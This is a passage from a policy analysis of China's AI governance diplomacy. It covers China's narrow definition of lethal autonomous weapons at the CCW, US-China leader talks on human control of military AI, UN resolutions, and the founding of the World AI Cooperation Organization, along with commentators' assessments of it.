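The EU Act exempts military AI, while the Initiative covers it in one sentence of the third proposal. That sentence asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using it. China had used almost the same words in a position paper on military AI in December 2021. The paper also asked states not to seek absolute military advantage, to keep weapons under human control at all times and to make sure that humans could halt them at any moment. The Initiative's sentence includes none of these requests.

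Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. China's early position sounded strict. AGORA's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* summarizes a December 2016 document in which China supported a legally binding protocol. On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and Stop Killer Robots (2018), a campaign for such a ban, listed China among 26 supporting states.

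China wanted a much narrower ban than the campaign did. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) points out that China's ban was "limited to use only", so countries could still develop and stockpile the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms.

China also defined the weapons very narrowly in a position paper that month, as an analysis in Lawfare observes. China (2022) reused the five features in a working paper that divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has all of these features:

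1. It is lethal.
2. It is autonomous, with no human intervention or control during the entire task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, regardless of conditions and targets.
5. It evolves, by learning on its own and expanding its abilities beyond what humans expect.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, comply with the laws of war and allow humans to suspend them at any time.

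A ban based on China's definition would not affect a drone that circles over a battlefield, finds enemy radars and attacks them without human approval, if its operator can recall it until it strikes. Such a drone is lethal and arguably autonomous, but it lacks at least three of the five features. It attacks only radars, it does not learn, and its operator can stop it, which would be enough on its own to exempt it.

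Without the button, the drone would fit neither category in the 2022 paper. It would still attack only radars and would not learn, so it would not be "unacceptable", but it would not be "acceptable" either because nobody could suspend it. The gap between the two categories is large and includes many of the weapons that worry other governments. A recallable drone can also fall into it if the enemy jams its radio link, or if it finds and hits a target faster than a person can react.

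A ban on weapons with all five features would require armies to give up very little, because the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks and few generals would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might learn to do something else. A narrow ban may still be the only kind that major military powers would accept, and a defender of the definition could point out that the CCW's ban on blinding lasers was also narrow.

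The Initiative's fifth proposal is that developers should show that AI is always under control, whereas under the definition a weapon is banned only if control is completely absent.

### Summits and the Geneva decision

China has been less consistent at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which are held outside the UN. It joined about 60 states in endorsing a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023, but declined to endorse the more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present supported a declaration, but China and the United States did not join it.

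China prefers the CCW, which its *Working paper* (2025) credits with an "irreplaceable role". This is probably partly because the CCW decides by consensus, so China can block a text there, while at a REAIM summit it can only refuse to sign.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to open treaty negotiations. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, blames the failure on Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names the United States. The conference told a group of experts to continue drafting rules until 2028. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*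 (2026), the group will also recommend whether the rules should be legally binding.

China accepted the outcome, which required the agreement of all 128 parties. The drafting will be a harder test of its position. If the experts adopt anything like the five features, even binding rules would not restrict the radar-hunting drone.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI directly since November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. A newspaper reported before the summit that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. The summaries both governments published included an agreement to hold talks on AI but no such pledge.

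American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI and issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

The clearest written result came from Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024. In their summaries of the meeting, both governments affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its summary, the White House also called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", wording very close to the Initiative's. The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could still analyze the radar data that convinces a president that missiles are on the way.

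Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject at the White House on 24 September 2026. Xi asked for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They nevertheless agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and the American side announced a regular dialogue. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues for going further, with direct channels for companies and researchers in the two countries to share safety information.

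The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed on military AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent using "SI", for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The news reports of an agreement on military AI are based on his CNBC interview.

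| Meeting | What governments put in writing | What rests on press reports or spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Agreement to hold talks on AI | A pledge on autonomous weapons and nuclear control, which did not appear |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Two separate summaries | Most of what the officials discussed |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudence with military AI | Nothing of importance |
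| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a safety channel, in the American account | How the channel would work |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI "always under human control", in China's account | A ban on autonomous AI in major military actions |

Bessent's version contains two different rules. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first rule would cover the radar-hunting drone, but the second might not, because one drone attacking one radar is hardly a major action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

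Checking compliance would be difficult even with a precise text. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not. The difference may be a single software setting, which an army could change after the inspectors leave.

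## How China has promoted the Initiative abroad and how others have responded

Since 2023, Chinese diplomats have put most of their effort into the three proposals that concern relations between states. The second proposal is about sovereignty. The fourth is about every country's equal right to AI, whatever its size or social system, and opposes "exclusive groups". The eleventh is about help for developing countries and an AI institution within the UN.

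The Initiative's objection to "exclusive groups" was probably aimed at the American chip controls and the G7, a group of rich democracies that was writing a code of conduct for AI developers that autumn.

An equal right to develop AI is of little use to a country that has no computers to run it. Under the fourth proposal, a Zambian university may be free to train a model, but nobody has a duty to sell it chips or lend it a data center. Only the eleventh proposal mentions help, and it specifies no amounts. China has tried to fill that gap in much of its later diplomacy.

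### From Bletchley to the Action Plan

| Date | Step | Backers | Proposal advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Declaration at the Bletchley summit | 28 countries, including China and the United States, plus the EU | Risk and control |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement at the Seoul summit | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign | None |
| July 2024 | UN resolution 78/311 | Consensus, with more than 140 co-sponsors | Help for developing countries |
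| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | A conference hosted by China | Sovereignty, equal rights, UN role |
| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All | China | Help for developing countries |
| December 2024 | Group of Friends on AI capacity-building | China and Zambia as chairs, later about 80 countries and UN bodies | Help for developing countries |
| February 2025 | Statement at the Paris summit | About 60 signatories, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | Wider access to AI |
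| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China | Sovereignty, UN role, help for developing countries |

China attended all three AI summits in the table, although Western governments had set their agendas. Around the time of the Paris summit, it created the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions and that, unlike the British and American institutes, it did not seem built to test advanced models at home.

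In 2024, China and the United States each sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the other's. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. The American resolution (78/265), adopted in March, covers safe and trustworthy AI in general and calls on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. The Chinese resolution (78/311), adopted on 1 July, is mainly about helping poorer countries catch up. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which a Chinese diplomat could quote against export controls. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI, so each government could support the other's without conceding much.

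*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) credits resolution 78/311 to the Group of Friends. This cannot be right, because the group first met in December 2024, five months after the General Assembly adopted the resolution.

The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, uses phrases such as "we agree" and "we decide" but has no list of signatories. It repeats the Initiative's call for equal rights, opportunities and rules and makes the UN the "main channel" for governance. It also adds a few points, including a promise to monitor AI's effect on jobs and a call to include the public in decisions through consultations and surveys.

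Neither the Declaration nor the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf published in English, uses the phrase "exclusive groups". The Declaration asks states only to "avoid technical barriers". China probably softened the wording so that more governments could support it. But the grievance remained, and in July 2026 Xi again asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

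The Action Plan has thirteen points and is more practical than the Initiative. It calls on countries with advanced AI to help others by building infrastructure, setting up joint laboratories, training people, sharing datasets and bringing buyers and suppliers together. It also suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". If Kenya recognized Chinese safety tests, for example, a chatbot that passed them could be sold there without being tested again. This would save a small regulator money, but Kenya would also be accepting China's view of what a chatbot should refuse to discuss.

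### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented the Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, the ministry counted 38 founding members but did not name the latest.

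SESEC places 16 of the first 37 countries in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's territory and population. By recent figures, their share of the population is closer to 40%, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

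The agreement commits WAICO to the "people-centered principle", so the Initiative's first slogan is now part of a treaty. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join, and the Council may admit non-members and international organizations as observers. According to SESEC, the organization's three priorities are building capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonizing technical standards among the organization's main functions.

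Neither the ministry's announcement nor SESEC's summary explains how the Council votes, who pays, what members must do or how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. The voting rule matters most, because a member such as Togo could block a Chinese proposal if the Council needs consensus, while China would probably have the largest say if votes are weighted by contributions.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later the ministry said that China was the first member to ratify it and that work to set up the organization was still under way. WAICO had 38 founding members but was not yet fully operating.

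WAICO also differs from the 2023 Initiative's eleventh proposal, in which China supported talks on a body within the UN. WAICO is independent and outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, although its founding agreement invokes the UN Charter.

The UN has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Action Plan supports. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, this was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and civil society. But the Dialogue is for discussion and cannot make rules. Having its own organization gives China a headquarters, a staff and a say over the agenda, none of which it could count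 on at the UN.

### What Xi offered in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference the day after the signing. In the speech, published in full as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he made three pledges for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminars
- AI application centers with six regional groups: ASEAN in Southeast Asia, the Arab League, the African Union, CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS
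- access for 30 countries to MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather

The training pledge is modest, at 1,000 places a year. If these were shared equally among the G77, the UN's main group of developing countries, each of its 130 or so members would get seven or eight. The weather system could reach far more people, because one working warning service can protect a whole coastline. Countries don't have to join WAICO to receive any of the three offers.

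Xi also called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this is his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading safety researcher joking at the conference that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators said that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information, and Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese companies' priorities.

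Also at the conference, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued an action plan for cooperation on AI development, promising "global public scientific goods" to the Global South. China's internet regulator issued an initiative on governing AI agents, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". The conference chair issued a statement supporting WAICO and calling for stronger safeguards for the most advanced models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). A chair's statement is easier to produce than a joint declaration because the host can issue it without asking every government present to sign.

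Other groups have used some of this language. A week later, ministers and officials from APEC, the forum of Pacific economies that includes the United States, met in Chengdu under the theme "Promoting AI Development for Good and for All". China chose the theme as host, and APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) commits members to little more than exchanges and cooperation. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian group that China co-founded, went further and agreed to coordinate governance rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

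The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, adopted their own statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, three weeks before Li proposed WAICO. The statement also linked AI to sovereignty and development, but it put the UN at the center.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Members have mostly given practical reasons for joining. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Caixin Global reports that he also offered to host the organization's Central Asian office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for better access to advanced models and computing power. Zambia was already working with China when it signed, having co-chaired the UN Group of Friends with it since 2024.

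The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for its Geneva dialogue. According to Graylin and colleagues, most non-government groups put safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity-building. China is offering the capacity-building that many governments say they want.

China can also point to its companies' products. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large model that anyone can download and modify. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that without such models China's bid to lead on AI governance would lack traction. A ministry in Dakar, for example, would benefit sooner from a cheap model it can run on its own servers than from a seat on a council.

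But many countries had not joined by the end of July, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU member. Thailand had not signed either, although its prime minister spoke at the conference. Seven BRICS members had signed (Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa), while India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not.

India also has a claim to speak for developing countries. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in the series of global AI summits held in a developing country. Free Press Journal's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that 88 countries adopted the summit's declaration, which begins with "democratizing AI resources", an aim very close to China's. That is more than twice WAICO's membership, though a government gives up much less by adopting a declaration than by joining an organization.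 China and the United States both supported the declaration.

The United States rejects global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said in New Delhi that "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Basu adds that the US AI plan's main diplomatic aim is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, but that Washington has cut the staff and funding that would help it do so.

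### How much have the signatures changed?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The remark, which Chinese media featured prominently, describes where the organization came from but does not endorse its rules. In the same speech, Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say. He also asked for shared standards based on international law. He is planning a UN fund for AI in developing countries, which would do some of the same work as WAICO.

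In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy or backed its proposed institutions. The claim about institutions was out of date within two months, though the one about endorsement may still hold. Basu expects developing countries to take what is useful from China, the EU and the United States without adopting any one side's values. A government that joins WAICO for training places and computing power is doing that. Brazil and Kenya both signed, and both have data protection laws that give individuals rights against companies and the state.

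Michael Caster, who works on China at the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, is more worried. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Central European think tank CEIAS, he argues that China's idea of sovereignty means in practice "deference to state control of information". In his view, WAICO can be effective without replacing other bodies. It can train officials, convene governments and set technical standards until Chinese practice looks normal, and its members can then promote that practice elsewhere. Caster sees Serbia's signature as a "wake-up call" for Europe.

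The mechanism is plausible, and the Initiative's lack of human rights language gives Caster's reading some support. But WAICO has not yet trained anyone or issued a standard, and Caster concedes that China's leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful". Many governments that restrict speech did so long before WAICO existed. WAICO's first training courses will be better evidence. A course on filtering political posts would support Caster's concern, though few would object to one on finding bias in hospital software.

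In the same collection, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO is mainly about norms. She calls it an "institutionalized container" for work that China already does with individual countries. Xi's speech fits this, since he offered the training, centers and weather system in China's name. Blablová expects the organization to be more useful to China as a channel for Chinese AI and as a standing group of supporters at the UN. Its 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, too few to pass a resolution on their own, but they could be its first co-sponsors.

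Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw poorer countries toward Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organizations have not been especially successful. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most, but wants a broader range of countries to sign before she concludes that it is gaining support. The eight governments that joined later in July did little to broaden the membership, since none is a major AI power or a close Western ally.

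Graylin, of the Asia Society, accepts much of the critics' case about China's motives but argues against a boycott. WAICO's program of training, computing and data closely matches what the UN fund would do, so a boycott would leave this work to China. Graylin and colleagues suggest that outsiders could become observers, help write testing standards and link WAICO's projects to the fund. This seems the better option for governments outside WAICO because an observer can easily find out what the courses teach, but the Council decides whom to admit.

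The offer to developing countries also depends on Chinese companies continuing to give away their best models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that a company cannot charge much for a model anyone can download, and fierce competition has already left the sector with little profit. The press reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, although company leaders told Graylin they had felt no pressure to close their models.

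Such limits would be hard to reconcile with the Initiative's support for open-source AI. A WAICO member that had built its public services on a Chinese open model could keep using the version it had downloaded but might not get the next one.
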